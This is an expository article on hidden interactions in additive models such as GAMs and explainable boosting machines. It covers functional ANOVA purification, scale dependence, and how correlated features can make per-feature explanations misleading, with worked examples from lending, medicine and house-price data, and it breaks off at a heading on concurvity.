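# Hidden interactions in models that look additive, and the risk of false transparency

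## Additive models and what a per-feature explanation promises

An additive explanation presents a model's output as a sum of separate contributions, one for each input. A lender might explain a declined application by listing the points lost for low income and heavy debts and the points gained for a long credit record. People like this form because they can read each contribution separately and check the total. But some effects occur only when several inputs take particular values together, and an explanation with one entry per input either omits these effects or wrongly assigns them to individual inputs. The result can be false transparency, in which an explanation is easy to read but does not support the conclusions readers draw from it.

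The problem is old in statistics. It came up again with software that explains individual predictions, and it now bears on attempts to break a neural network's behaviour into understood parts. It is easiest to see in models that are additive by design.

### The form of an additive model

A model, in the sense used here, takes a list of measured inputs, its features, and returns a prediction. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced the class that now goes by the abbreviation GAM:

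g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value given the features, and β₀ is the baseline for every case. Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows what one feature adds at each of its values. The curves can bend, jump or level off. If they are all straight lines, the formula reduces to ordinary linear or logistic regression. The link function g is a fixed transformation of the outcome's scale. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the usual choice is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equals zero when p is one half and has no upper or lower limit. Hastie and Tibshirani preferred it to a sum of probabilities because such a sum can fall below 0 or above 1.

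Suppose a lender predicts default from three features. The numbers are invented.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Yearly income | $32,000: +0.4 | $95,000: −0.8 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45%: +0.9 | 45%: +0.9 |
| Length of credit history | 9 years: −0.3 | 25 years: −1.1 |
| Total (log-odds of default) | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Probability of default | 27% | 5% |

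A reader can calculate a prediction by looking up each feature's value on its curve and adding the results to the baseline. Applicant A's total is −1.0, and applying the inverse link gives a probability of 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27. Both applicants have the same debt burden, so it adds 0.9 to each total, regardless of their other features.

### Interaction and correlation

An interaction breaks that last property. It is a part of a function that no sum of functions of fewer features can reproduce. To check for an interaction between two features, we can change x₁ from one value to another, note how much the output changes, and then repeat this with x₂ held at a different value. In an additive function the two output changes are always equal, because the x₂ term is constant during each change and cancels. They are far from equal in a model of hourly bike rentals from *Interpretability-by-Design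 with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), where going from 8 a.m. to 10 a.m. lowers the predicted rentals by 353 on a working day and raises them by 134 on a day off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour, which averages the two patterns.

A feature's main effect is the part of a function that depends on that feature alone. Identifying this part requires a stated rule for splitting the function, because there is more than one way to divide it between single features and pairs. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) stresses that "interaction" in the statistical sense means only that separate effects do not add. The term does not imply any mechanism, and two causes of a disease can interact in this sense without any biological synergy.

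Readers often confuse interaction with correlation. Correlation is a property of the data, in which certain feature values tend to occur together, while interaction is a property of a function. Older borrowers tend to have longer credit histories, so age and history are correlated, but a model may still add a separate term for each, with no interaction between them. Features can also interact without being correlated. If a game pays a prize when two independently tossed fair coins match, the coins are uncorrelated, but the prize depends entirely on their interaction. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict whether the game pays.

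### Pair terms, and why hospitals, lenders and courts want such models

In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added a small number of two-feature terms to the GAM and called the result a GA2M. Each pair term appears as a heat map. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released explainable boosting machines as open-source software in *InterpretML*. These models build every curve from many shallow decision trees, training on one feature at a time in rotation, and can select pair terms automatically. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each feature its own small neural network and added up the networks' outputs.

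The best-known argument for using additive models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the team refused to try it on patients because it had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

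Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA2M to data on 14,199 of these patients. The asthma effect appeared as a term that a doctor could delete or redraw. So did similarly suspect effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. One pair term showed an interaction between age and cancer. Risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but among cancer patients it was highest for the youngest.

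Readability did not reduce accuracy here. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, the GAM scored 0.854 and the GA2M 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, a standard opaque method. On Californian house prices, however, Agarwal and colleagues found that their additive model's error was about 14 per cent larger than that of an unrestricted neural network. A likely reason is that latitude and longitude specify a location only in combination.

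Lenders and courts have a further motive, since the law may require them to give reasons for their decisions. Criminal justice also has a long history of using point scores. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces the practice to a 1928 parole score and gives a modern example that an algorithm learned from data. The modern score adds a point for two or more prior arrests and another for release between the ages of 18 and 24, among other items, and subtracts one for release at 40 or older.

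### Readable models and explanations fitted afterwards

Each of these models consists entirely of its curves. *DNAMite* (2024) gives a usable standard for such "glass-box" models, which is that a collection of simple plots describes them completely. Other methods explain an opaque model after it is built. The explanation may be a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one, or a feature attribution such as Shapley values, which gives each feature a single number for its contribution to an output.

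Rudin objects to this practice because an explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation with 90 per cent fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's output in 90 per cent of cases, is wrong in one case in ten. An explanation can also match the outputs closely while relying on inputs that the model doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-offending. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could not show whether COMPAS used race, because it approximated the scores without reproducing how COMPAS calculated them.

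Rudin's remedy, to use a readable model from the start, removes the gap between explanation and calculation but does not guarantee that anyone can make sense of the calculation. Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote that a GAM is interpretable only if its features are. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that experts may be unable to justify the terms of an explainable boosting machine, and proposes pruning or extending the model on expert advice, although this loses some accuracy.

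### Additivity depends on the scale

Whether a function is additive depends on the scale of its output. The product x₁ · x₂ is an interaction because raising x₁ by one adds x₂ to the result, so the effect of one feature depends on the other. But for positive numbers, the logarithm of the product is a sum, log x₁ + log x₂. In a simulation of 1,000 cases in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the logarithm of the outcome was a sum of two features plus noise. The interaction coefficient was −0.02, well within chance, in a regression on the logarithm, but it was statistically significant in a regression on the raw outcome.

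Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of the outcome's scale makes it disappear. A reversal of direction is not removable, because stretching or squeezing the scale cannot turn a harm into a benefit. They cite a British study of endometrial cancer in which, among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of hormone replacement had 1.54 times the risk of those who had not. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67.

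In the loan model, suppose both applicants cut their debt payments from 45 to 15 per cent of income, and the debt curve falls from +0.9 to −0.1 over that range. Each applicant's total log-odds falls by exactly 1.0. Applicant A's probability of default falls from 27 to 12 per cent, a drop of 15 points, while applicant B's falls from 4.7 to 1.8 per cent, a drop of about 3. The model has no interactions in log-odds, but it does in probabilities, where the effect of every feature depends on the values of the others. The debt curve is correct for both applicants, but neither can work out from it alone how much their risk would fall.

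There is also not always a right scale to choose. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. For example, using figures from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, suppose a treatment raises one group's outcome from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. The effect is the same on the additive scale, since both outcomes rise by 5, but it differs on the multiplicative scale, since the first outcome doubles and the second rises by a third.

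Data on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer, reviewed by Berrington de González and Cox, show that the choice of scale can determine whether two factors appear to interact. Compared with people exposed to neither, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, asbestos workers 10.2 times, and people exposed to both 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate risks predicts 221.3, and adding them (counting the shared baseline once) predicts 30.9. The data therefore show a strong negative interaction on the multiplicative scale and, within statistical error, none on the additive scale. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special campaign to stop smoking. The additive scale is the relevant one for that question, and it suggests they did not, since smoking adds about as much risk for them as for everyone else.

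### Four promises

A reader who sees a list of contributions is likely to assume that the terms add up to the output, that each term can be read alone, that no other terms are possible, and that the explanation holds for new inputs. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

The sum is the safest of them when the model itself is additive. Agarwal and colleagues call their curves "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, which is true on the log-odds scale. It is no longer true if the same curves belong to a surrogate. If the lender's real model were opaque and the table above were an imitation of it, every line would be just as easy to read, but the total could still differ from the score used to decide the loan.

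When an additive model includes pair terms, its prediction is still an exact sum, but a single curve no longer shows a feature's whole effect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* also fitted a GA2M to the bike rentals, and the hour appeared in one curve and seven heat maps. Moving from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day lowered the model's prediction by between 257 and 430 rentals in the middle 90 per cent of cases, depending on the other features. When 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour, they got 34 per cent right from the GA2M's plots and 54 per cent right from plots with a separate curve for each condition. Even the better score is not high for a format designed to be readable. The study was small and did not balance the order of the two formats.

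The way a model's predictions are divided into feature effects may not be unique, even when its formula is completely public. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) show that effects can move between single-feature and pair terms without changing any prediction. Hastie and Tibshirani had already noted that when features depend on each other, different sets of curves can produce the same fitted surface. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, therefore urge caution in calling such models interpretable.

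The pneumonia model shows how an explanation can fail on new inputs. Its terms add up, the asthma term is legible, and its predictions are good for patients whom doctors treat as they did before. But if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose the intensive care that had kept their risk low. The heart-rate curve is also misleading. No patient in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered normal rates as zero, yet the curve runs straight across that range. If a clinic entered a healthy rate of 72, the model would add a contribution based on no patients with recorded rates in that range. In both cases the formula still describes the model's arithmetic exactly, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about patients. A surrogate may not even describe the model on inputs unlike those used to measure its fidelity.

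## How one function can be written with different single-feature and pair effects

When an additive model contains pair terms, the same predictions can be divided between single-feature terms and pair terms in more than one way, because a pair term can include any function of either feature alone. Suppose a lender's model has a curve for income and a heat map for income and debt together. Someone could add 0.3 to the income curve at every income below $40,000 and subtract 0.3 from the heat map at the same incomes. Every applicant would get the same risk score as before, but the curve would now show a heavier penalty for low earners.

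This ambiguity exists in a mild form even without pair terms. As Zhang and colleagues note, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged. This does little harm, because the curves keep their shapes and centring each one on zero removes the ambiguity. Pair terms cause more trouble because whole shapes can move between them and the single-feature curves, which can even reverse the direction of a feature's apparent effect.

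### Four descriptions of one function

Lengerich and colleagues show this with a function of two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. It returns +0.25 when the features differ and −0.25 when they match. Each row below is a complete additive model of that function. Within each row, x₂ has the same single-feature effect as x₁.

| Baseline | Effect of x₁ at 0 and at 1 | Pair term, both 0 | Pair term, one of them 1 | Pair term, both 1 |
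|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.75 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

When both features are 1, the top row gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.25, and the second row gives −0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 1 = −0.25. The rows also agree for the other inputs. Yet each feature on its own raises the output by 0.5 in the top row, lowers it by 0.5 in the second, and has no effect in the last two. Statisticians sometimes follow a "reluctance" principle, preferring a main effect to an interaction when both predict equally well. Lengerich and colleagues point out that this principle gives no basis for choosing between the top two rows, because their main effects have the same size and opposite directions.

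Products of continuous features have the same problem. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product in the first expression accounts for a third of the output's variance. The second expression has no separate terms for x₁ and x₂, so its product accounts for all the variance. The expressions differ only in where they place each feature's zero, which is also what changes when we convert a temperature from Celsius to kelvins.

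### AND and OR under equal weights

One way to choose a split is to attribute as much of the function as possible to single features, using averages. Suppose all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common. The function AND returns 1 only if both features are 1, so its overall average is 0.25. Its average is 0.5 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = 0. The main effect of x₁ is therefore +0.25 when x₁ = 1 and −0.25 when x₁ = 0, and the same holds for x₂. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the overall average and both main effects.

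OR returns 1 if at least one feature is 1, and its average is 0.75. The same calculation gives the following sums, with terms in the order baseline, x₁, x₂, interaction.

| x₁, x₂ | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |
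| 1, 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 | 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1 |

AND and OR have identical main effects. Their interactions are equal in size and both follow the pattern of XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one feature is 1. The interactions have opposite signs, although Lengerich and colleagues call them identical. When the features match, AND's interaction raises the output and OR's lowers it.

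One lender might reject applicants who have both a low income and heavy debts, while another rejects applicants who have either. If the four combinations of income and debt level are equally common, the two lenders' centred single-feature curves are identical. An applicant who has both problems and sees only these curves can't tell whether fixing one would be enough to avoid rejection.

### The conditions that fix a unique split

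The averaging rule is a small case of the functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance. It writes any function F as a sum of terms of increasing order:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

To make the split unique, we need a set of weights w that describes how common each combination of feature values is. Each main effect must then have a weighted average of zero. Each pair term must average to zero over one of its features while the other stays fixed at any value:

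Σ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 0, summing over xᵢ for every xⱼ, and over xⱼ for every xᵢ.

The same rule applies to terms with three or more features. Equivalently, each term is uncorrelated with any function that uses only some of its features. A pair term that meets this condition contains nothing that a single-feature curve could express, and Lengerich and colleagues call it a pure interaction effect.

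Wassily Hoeffding introduced the idea in 1948 for independent features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) credits Charles Stone with extending it to dependent features in 1994 and Giles Hooker with recasting it as an optimisation problem in 2007. When features are independent, ordinary averages give the pure terms directly, as they did for AND and OR. All the terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. When features are dependent, ordinary averages no longer isolate the pure terms, and finding them takes more work.

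### Purification, step by step

Lengerich and colleagues found a simple way to do this for models whose terms are tables of numbers, including those built from decision trees. Their procedure subtracts the weighted mean of each row and column from a pair table and adds it to the matching single-feature effect, so the model's predictions don't change.

Suppose a model represents AND entirely in its pair term, with a baseline of 0 and no single-feature effects. With equal weights, the procedure works as follows.

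| Step | Pair term at x₁ = 0 (x₂ = 0, x₂ = 1) | Pair term at x₁ = 1 (x₂ = 0, x₂ = 1) | Single-feature effects at 0 and at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | x₁: 0, 0; x₂: 0, 0 |
| Move the row means, 0 and 0.5, to x₁ | 0, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 | x₁: 0, +0.5; x₂: 0, 0 |
| Move the column means, −0.25 and +0.25, to x₂ | +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | x₁: 0, +0.5; x₂: −0.25, +0.25 |
| Move the mean of x₁'s effect, 0.25, to the baseline | +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | x₁: −0.25, +0.25; x₂: −0.25, +0.25 |

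Every row and column of the pair table now has mean zero, so the procedure stops at the split calculated earlier. If the weights are unequal, correcting the columns can make the row means nonzero again, and the procedure has to alternate between rows and columns until the remaining means are negligible. In a model with higher-order terms, it starts with the largest sets of features and works down from triples to pairs, then to single features, and finally to the baseline.

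Lengerich and colleagues give two convergence theorems. If the weights are equal along the rows or along the columns, one pass over both is enough. For other non-degenerate weights, the second theorem bounds the number of steps by log₂(M₀/ε), where M₀ measures the total to be moved at the start and ε is the acceptable remainder. This bound implies that the remainder halves at each step, which is too optimistic when features are strongly correlated. If each of the two matching combinations in the AND table makes up 47.5 per cent of cases and each of the others 2.5 per cent, the leftover means shrink by only a tenth at each step after the first correction. The procedure still converges, but more slowly than the theorem states. In simulations with random tables, almost all the movement took place in the first iteration.

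Purification gives the same result whether we start with rows or columns. We also get the same result whether we purify several models before averaging them or after. This is convenient for tree models, which are often averages of many versions fitted to resampled data.

### What purification changed in trained models

Lengerich and colleagues compared a model built with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, with a GA2M. They allowed the XGBoost model at most two successive splits on any path through a tree, so it could contain no interaction of more than two features. A whole tree could still involve three features, because its two branches could split on different ones. Nothing in the XGBoost model's training favours single-feature effects over pair effects, whereas the GA2M fits its single-feature curves before its pair terms.

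The first dataset concerned COMPAS, the re-offending score discussed earlier. In 2016 ProPublica released records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores and whether they re-offended. The models used yes-or-no features for age under 25, age over 45, race, sex and whether the charge was a misdemeanour. One set of models predicted re-offending and another imitated the COMPAS score. Many main effects read directly from the boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in ordinary GAMs and in purified models. After purification, the boosted trees' effects agreed much better with those of the other models. An auditor who read the raw terms could therefore have reported that a characteristic lowered the score when, in the purified version of the same model, it raised the score.

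The second dataset came from the 1990 US census and gives median house prices for districts of California. The raw pair term for latitude and longitude showed its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. A heat map has a cell for every combination of latitude and longitude, including places where nobody lives, and the raw term also included single-feature effects produced by the expensive areas around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification moved these effects into the separate curves for latitude and longitude, and the peak in the ocean disappeared. The model's prediction for a house in the ocean did not change, because purification never changes predictions.

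In the third test, the models predicted death during the hospital stay for patients in MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database. Purification hardly changed the GA2M's curve for age. It had a much larger effect on the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, because this feature was in many pair terms. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since purification adds nothing to the model, that roughness must already have been in the pair terms, where readers of the single-feature curves could not see it.

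This ambiguity can also mislead researchers designing experiments. A 2016 study tested whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants, using simulated data with labels such as "interaction only" and "synergistic". Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas behind the simulations and found that the "interaction only" formula had main effects too. Those in the "synergistic" formula were three times as large, while the pure interaction was the same size in both. So the study varied the main effects while appearing to vary the type of interaction. Its pessimistic conclusion about random forests does not follow, because the forests may have detected interactions more easily when the features had stronger main effects.

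### Why fitting the main effects first helps

A GA2M needs less correction because it first fits the best single-feature curves and then fits pair terms to the residuals, the errors that remain. If the curves capture everything that single features can explain, the residuals contain little that a pair term could wrongly absorb. XGBoost does not follow this order, so when a tree splits on two features, the second split may capture an effect that belongs to only one of them.

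The separation is imperfect in practice, as the blood urea curve showed. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes another case, in which an explainable boosting machine searches satellite images for overshooting tops, the domes that rise above severe thunderstorms. One of its three pair terms showed an unexpected relationship between infrared readings and a measure of cool, high-contrast cloud. The developers concluded that the term was correcting the main effects, because it had been fitted after them, to their residuals. Someone who read its heat map as a fact about storms would have been misled by the order of fitting.

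Fitting in stages can also reduce accuracy. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *pureGAM* that a pure pair term for features 1 and 2 may still be correlated with the main effect of feature 3, because purity concerns only a term's own features. The best curves for a model without pair terms then differ from the best curves for a model with them. If the first stage's curves stay fixed, the second stage cannot correct them. Fitting all terms jointly avoids this problem, which does not arise if the features are independent.

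### The split depends on the assumed population

Purification gives one answer for each set of weights, but someone has to choose the weights. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) makes the same point about the functional ANOVA in general. In the AND example, the main effect of x₁ is a step of 0.5 because x₂ equals 1 in half of all cases. If the features are independent, the same function gives a step of 0.9 when x₂ equals 1 in 90 per cent of cases, and a step of 0.1 when x₂ equals 1 in 10 per cent of cases.

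Changing the weights can also reverse the direction of a main effect. In the bike-rental model described earlier, going from 8 to 10 a.m. lowered predicted rentals by 353 on a working day and raised them by 134 on a day off. If the hour and the type of day were the only features, an ordinary week with five working days would give a main effect of about −214 for this change. Equal weights for the two types of day would give about −110. In a resort where only a fifth of days were working days, the main effect would be about +37. Each figure is a correct average for its population, but the predicted change on any single day is either −353 or +134.

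Lengerich and colleagues tried three sets of weights. Uniform weights are the same for every combination of values, empirical weights use the frequencies in the training data, and a smoothed version adds the two together. The choice of weights changed the blood urea curve, especially near a level of 50, enough to suggest different accounts of the risk. In the COMPAS models, it changed the size of the main effects considerably. The paper says in one sentence that it occasionally changed their signs too, but later says that it did not.

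Uniform weights are easy to compute but can include impossible combinations of features. In the COMPAS data, they would give a quarter of the weight in a pair term for "under 25" and "over 45" to people who are both. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the right choice but acknowledge that it is seldom known. Even then, the explanation depends on where and when the data were collected. If a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere, the purified curves for its own patients may differ from the published ones, although the model is identical.

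Even complete knowledge of the population sometimes doesn't determine how a function splits into single-feature and pair effects. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) proves that for features with a limited number of categories, the full split is unique only if every combination of values can occur. Suppose no patient in a set of medical records takes both of two drugs. Only three combinations remain (neither drug, the first alone and the second alone), and a baseline with two main effects can reproduce any three outputs exactly, so no analysis of these patients can show whether the drugs interact. In a more extreme case, two features are always equal, and a model can give the whole effect to either one. The usual remedy is to choose the simplest description, which is a reasonable convention, but we learn nothing new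 about the model by adopting it.

Empty combinations are normal in real data. A standard mushroom dataset has 22 categorical features with about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, and the data contain at most 8,124 of them.

### Models that are pure by construction

Purification corrects a model's terms after training, whereas some newer models build the purity conditions into training. One of them, pureGAM by Sun and colleagues, meets the conditions exactly for categorical features by encoding their values so that every possible term averages to zero. For numerical features, it adds a penalty for averages that differ from zero, so purity is only approximate. Sun and colleagues prove that the best-fitting set of pure terms is unique under a mild condition on the data. Requiring purity does not reduce the accuracy the model can reach, because it rules out only alternative ways of writing a function,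 not the function itself.

A condition weaker than purity does not guarantee a unique split. GAMI-Net, an earlier neural model with pair terms, requires each pair term to be uncorrelated only with the two fitted main effects, whereas purity requires it to be uncorrelated with every possible function of either feature. Sun and colleagues show the difference with the function x₁x₂ on data spread evenly over the triangle where both features are at least 0 and their sum is at most 1. GAMI-Net's condition allows a split in which x₁ has no main effect and x₂ has the main effect (x₂ − 1/3)/10. It also allows the same split with the features swapped.

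Of 23 real datasets, pureGAM had a lower prediction error than GAMI-Net on 17 and a lower error than the explainable boosting machine on 18. Its terms were purer than GAMI-Net's on all 23.

A pair term can mislead even when it is unique. Sun and colleagues used pureGAM to predict how long people take to complete online questionnaires. One important pair term, for the numbers of text and multiple-choice questions, added time when a questionnaire had many of one type and few of the other, and subtracted 3.7 minutes when it had many of both. They found the subtraction surprising and concluded that respondents to long questionnaires lose patience and answer carelessly. They may be right, but the signs of the effects are weak evidence for it. Every row and column of a pure two-by-two table must average to zero, so if one corner is positive, its two neighbours must be negative. The table shows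 only that the two types of question together take less time than their main effects predict, just as OR returns less than its main effects predict when both features are 1. The same pattern would appear if long questionnaires contained quicker questions.

Other recent work makes pure terms easier to compute for existing models. The original purification procedure needs weights for every combination of values, which are hard to estimate when there are many features. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, estimates these terms from a sample of data by solving a separate least-squares problem for each tree. On nine real datasets, the main effects and pair terms reproduced the models' outputs with an error of at most 3 per cent of the variance. For Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude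 accounted for 4 per cent of the variance of the model's output. The figure for the same model was 16 per cent with TreeSHAP, a popular tool that computes Shapley values for tree models.

In their work on the generalized functional ANOVA, Ferrere and colleagues derive an explicit set of building blocks for the pure terms when numerical features depend on each other. They assume that the features have a limited range and that no region within it is empty. In tests on six datasets, main effects and pair terms explained at least 85 per cent of the variance of every model's output, and for some models main effects alone reached that level. Part of the unexplained variance comes from the estimation method. For example, a neural additive model of Californian house prices has only main effects, so the method should have recovered all of its variance, but it recovered 94 per cent.

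Neural versions of the functional ANOVA are also moving beyond pairs. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) introduced a design that requires the user to specify its terms in advance, which becomes impractical for larger groups of features. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed list with a random search for important terms. *SCAN* (2026) criticises that search as hard to scale and offers a faster way to select high-order terms.

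The importance of such terms varies greatly from task to task. In their study of categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects alone reproduced a mushroom classifier almost perfectly. For a model that classified poker hands, main effects explained 0.3 per cent of the variance. The value of a hand depends on how its cards combine, so a single card has almost no effect of its own. A list of single-card effects would be accurate but would leave out nearly everything the model does.

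## How correlated features let an additive model imitate an interaction

The area of a rectangular field is its width times its length. Width and length interact, because an extra metre of width adds more area to a long field than to a short one. But if every field in a dataset is square, the additive formula (width² + length²)/2 also gives every area exactly. Both formulas give 400 for a field of 20 by 20 metres. For a field of 10 by 40 metres, the product still gives 400, but the additive formula gives 850.

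In symbols, x₁x₂ equals ½x₁² + ½x₂² whenever x₁ = x₂. Accuracy on such data can't show that the features interact, because a model without an interaction makes the same predictions. Collecting data on more square fields would not help. Features in real datasets are rarely identical, but they are often strongly correlated, and an additive model can then imitate an interaction almost as well.

### How accurate the imitation can be

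Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with correlation r, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is again x₁x₂, without noise. In the additive model with the lowest mean squared error, the errors average zero at every value of x₁. Otherwise, we could lower the mean squared error by moving x₁'s curve up or down at that value. The same holds for x₂.

At a given x₁, the other feature has mean rx₁ and variance 1 − r². The product therefore averages rx₁² there, and x₂² averages r²x₁² + 1 − r². The overall average of the product is r, which serves as the baseline. If both curves have the form a(x² − 1), the model's average prediction at a given x₁ is

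r + a(x₁² − 1) + ar²(x₁² − 1).

This must equal rx₁², which requires a(1 + r²) = r. The best additive fit is therefore

r + a(x₁² − 1) + a(x₂² − 1), with a = r/(1 + r²).

The variance of the product is 1 + r², and the variance of the fit is 4a²(1 + r²). The fit therefore explains 4r²/(1 + r²)² of the product's variance. The last column of the table gives the error when we apply each fit, unchanged, to data with uncorrelated features.

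| Correlation r | Coefficient a | Share of variance explained | Mean squared error on uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.80 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a model with no interaction explains 99 per cent of the variance of an outcome that is purely the product of two features. On uncorrelated data, the same model captures none of the product's variance, which contributes 1 to the error. The model's baseline of 0.9 adds 0.81 and its two curves add 0.99, for a total of about 2.80. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. The error on uncorrelated data grows as the imitation on the original data gets closer.

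The curves also depend on the sign of the correlation. They are U-shaped at r = 0.9 and inverted U-shaped at r = −0.9. The outcome is x₁x₂ in both cases, so the difference comes only from the population, as it can with purified curves.

Noise makes the remaining 1 per cent hard to detect. If we add noise with variance 1 to the outcome at r = 0.9, the best additive model explains 63.7 per cent of the variance and the true formula explains 64.4 per cent. A program that chooses pair terms by how much they reduce the remaining error, like the GA2M of Lou and colleagues, may well leave this pair out.

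Correlation can also make an additive effect look like an interaction. Suppose the outcome is x₁², and an analyst fits straight lines for both features plus their product. At r = 0.9 the product explains about 90 per cent of the variance, so the analyst reports a strong interaction that doesn't exist.

### A pair term with the wrong sign

Even when a model includes the pair term, dependence between features affects how we divide the output between that term and the curves. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, consider x₁x₂ when both features range evenly between −1 and 1 and are always equal. Each curve is the average output given its feature, so the curves are x₁² and x₂² (ignoring constants). Subtracting them from the output leaves x₁x₂ − x₁² − x₂² for the pair term, which equals −x₁x₂ because the features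 are equal. If both are 0.8, the output is 0.64, each curve contributes 0.64, and the pair term contributes −0.64. A reader of the pair term would think the combination lowers the output.

This depends on how we purify, although Enouen and Liu present it as an effect of purification itself. Subtracting both averages in full counts the same effect twice, so the pair term has to cancel the surplus. The procedure of Lengerich and colleagues would move x₁² to the first curve, leaving nothing to move to the second and a pair term of zero on these data. This avoids the wrong sign, but the explanation then shows no interaction.

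Enouen and Liu acknowledge that real features are not so extremely dependent, but they expect similar, milder problems. The normal features above show one. If we subtract both averages, the pair term varies as (1 − 2r)t² along the line where both features equal t, so it curves the wrong way, downward, once the correlation r exceeds 0.5.

### Testing a model on combinations that the data lack

The two formulas for the area of a field are easy to tell apart if we can try them on fields that are not square. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) turns this idea into a general test. The test swaps the value of one feature between two data points, then subtracts the sum of the model's outputs at the two new points from the sum at the two original points. If every combination of feature values counts as a possible input, the result is zero for all pairs of points and all features if and only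 if the model is additive. For square fields with sides of 1 and 2, swapping the widths gives two fields of 1 by 2. The product formula gives 1 + 4 − 2 − 2 = 1, and the sum-of-squares formula gives 1 + 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0.

This test shows whether the model contains an interaction, not whether the world does. A neural network trained only on square fields might learn either formula or a mixture of the two, since its training data wouldn't favor one over the other.

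Di Cecco also used the average squared result as a penalty when training a small neural network on Californian house prices. Without the penalty, the network's mean squared error was 0.370. A light penalty removed 91 per cent of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 0.008. The strongest penalty removed almost all of it and raised the error to 0.470. The network evidently did not need most of its interactions to predict well. Correlated features may be part of the reason, since single-feature curves can replace an interaction with little added error when its features move together. But some of the removed interactions may have been noise that the network had fitted.

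### Concurvity

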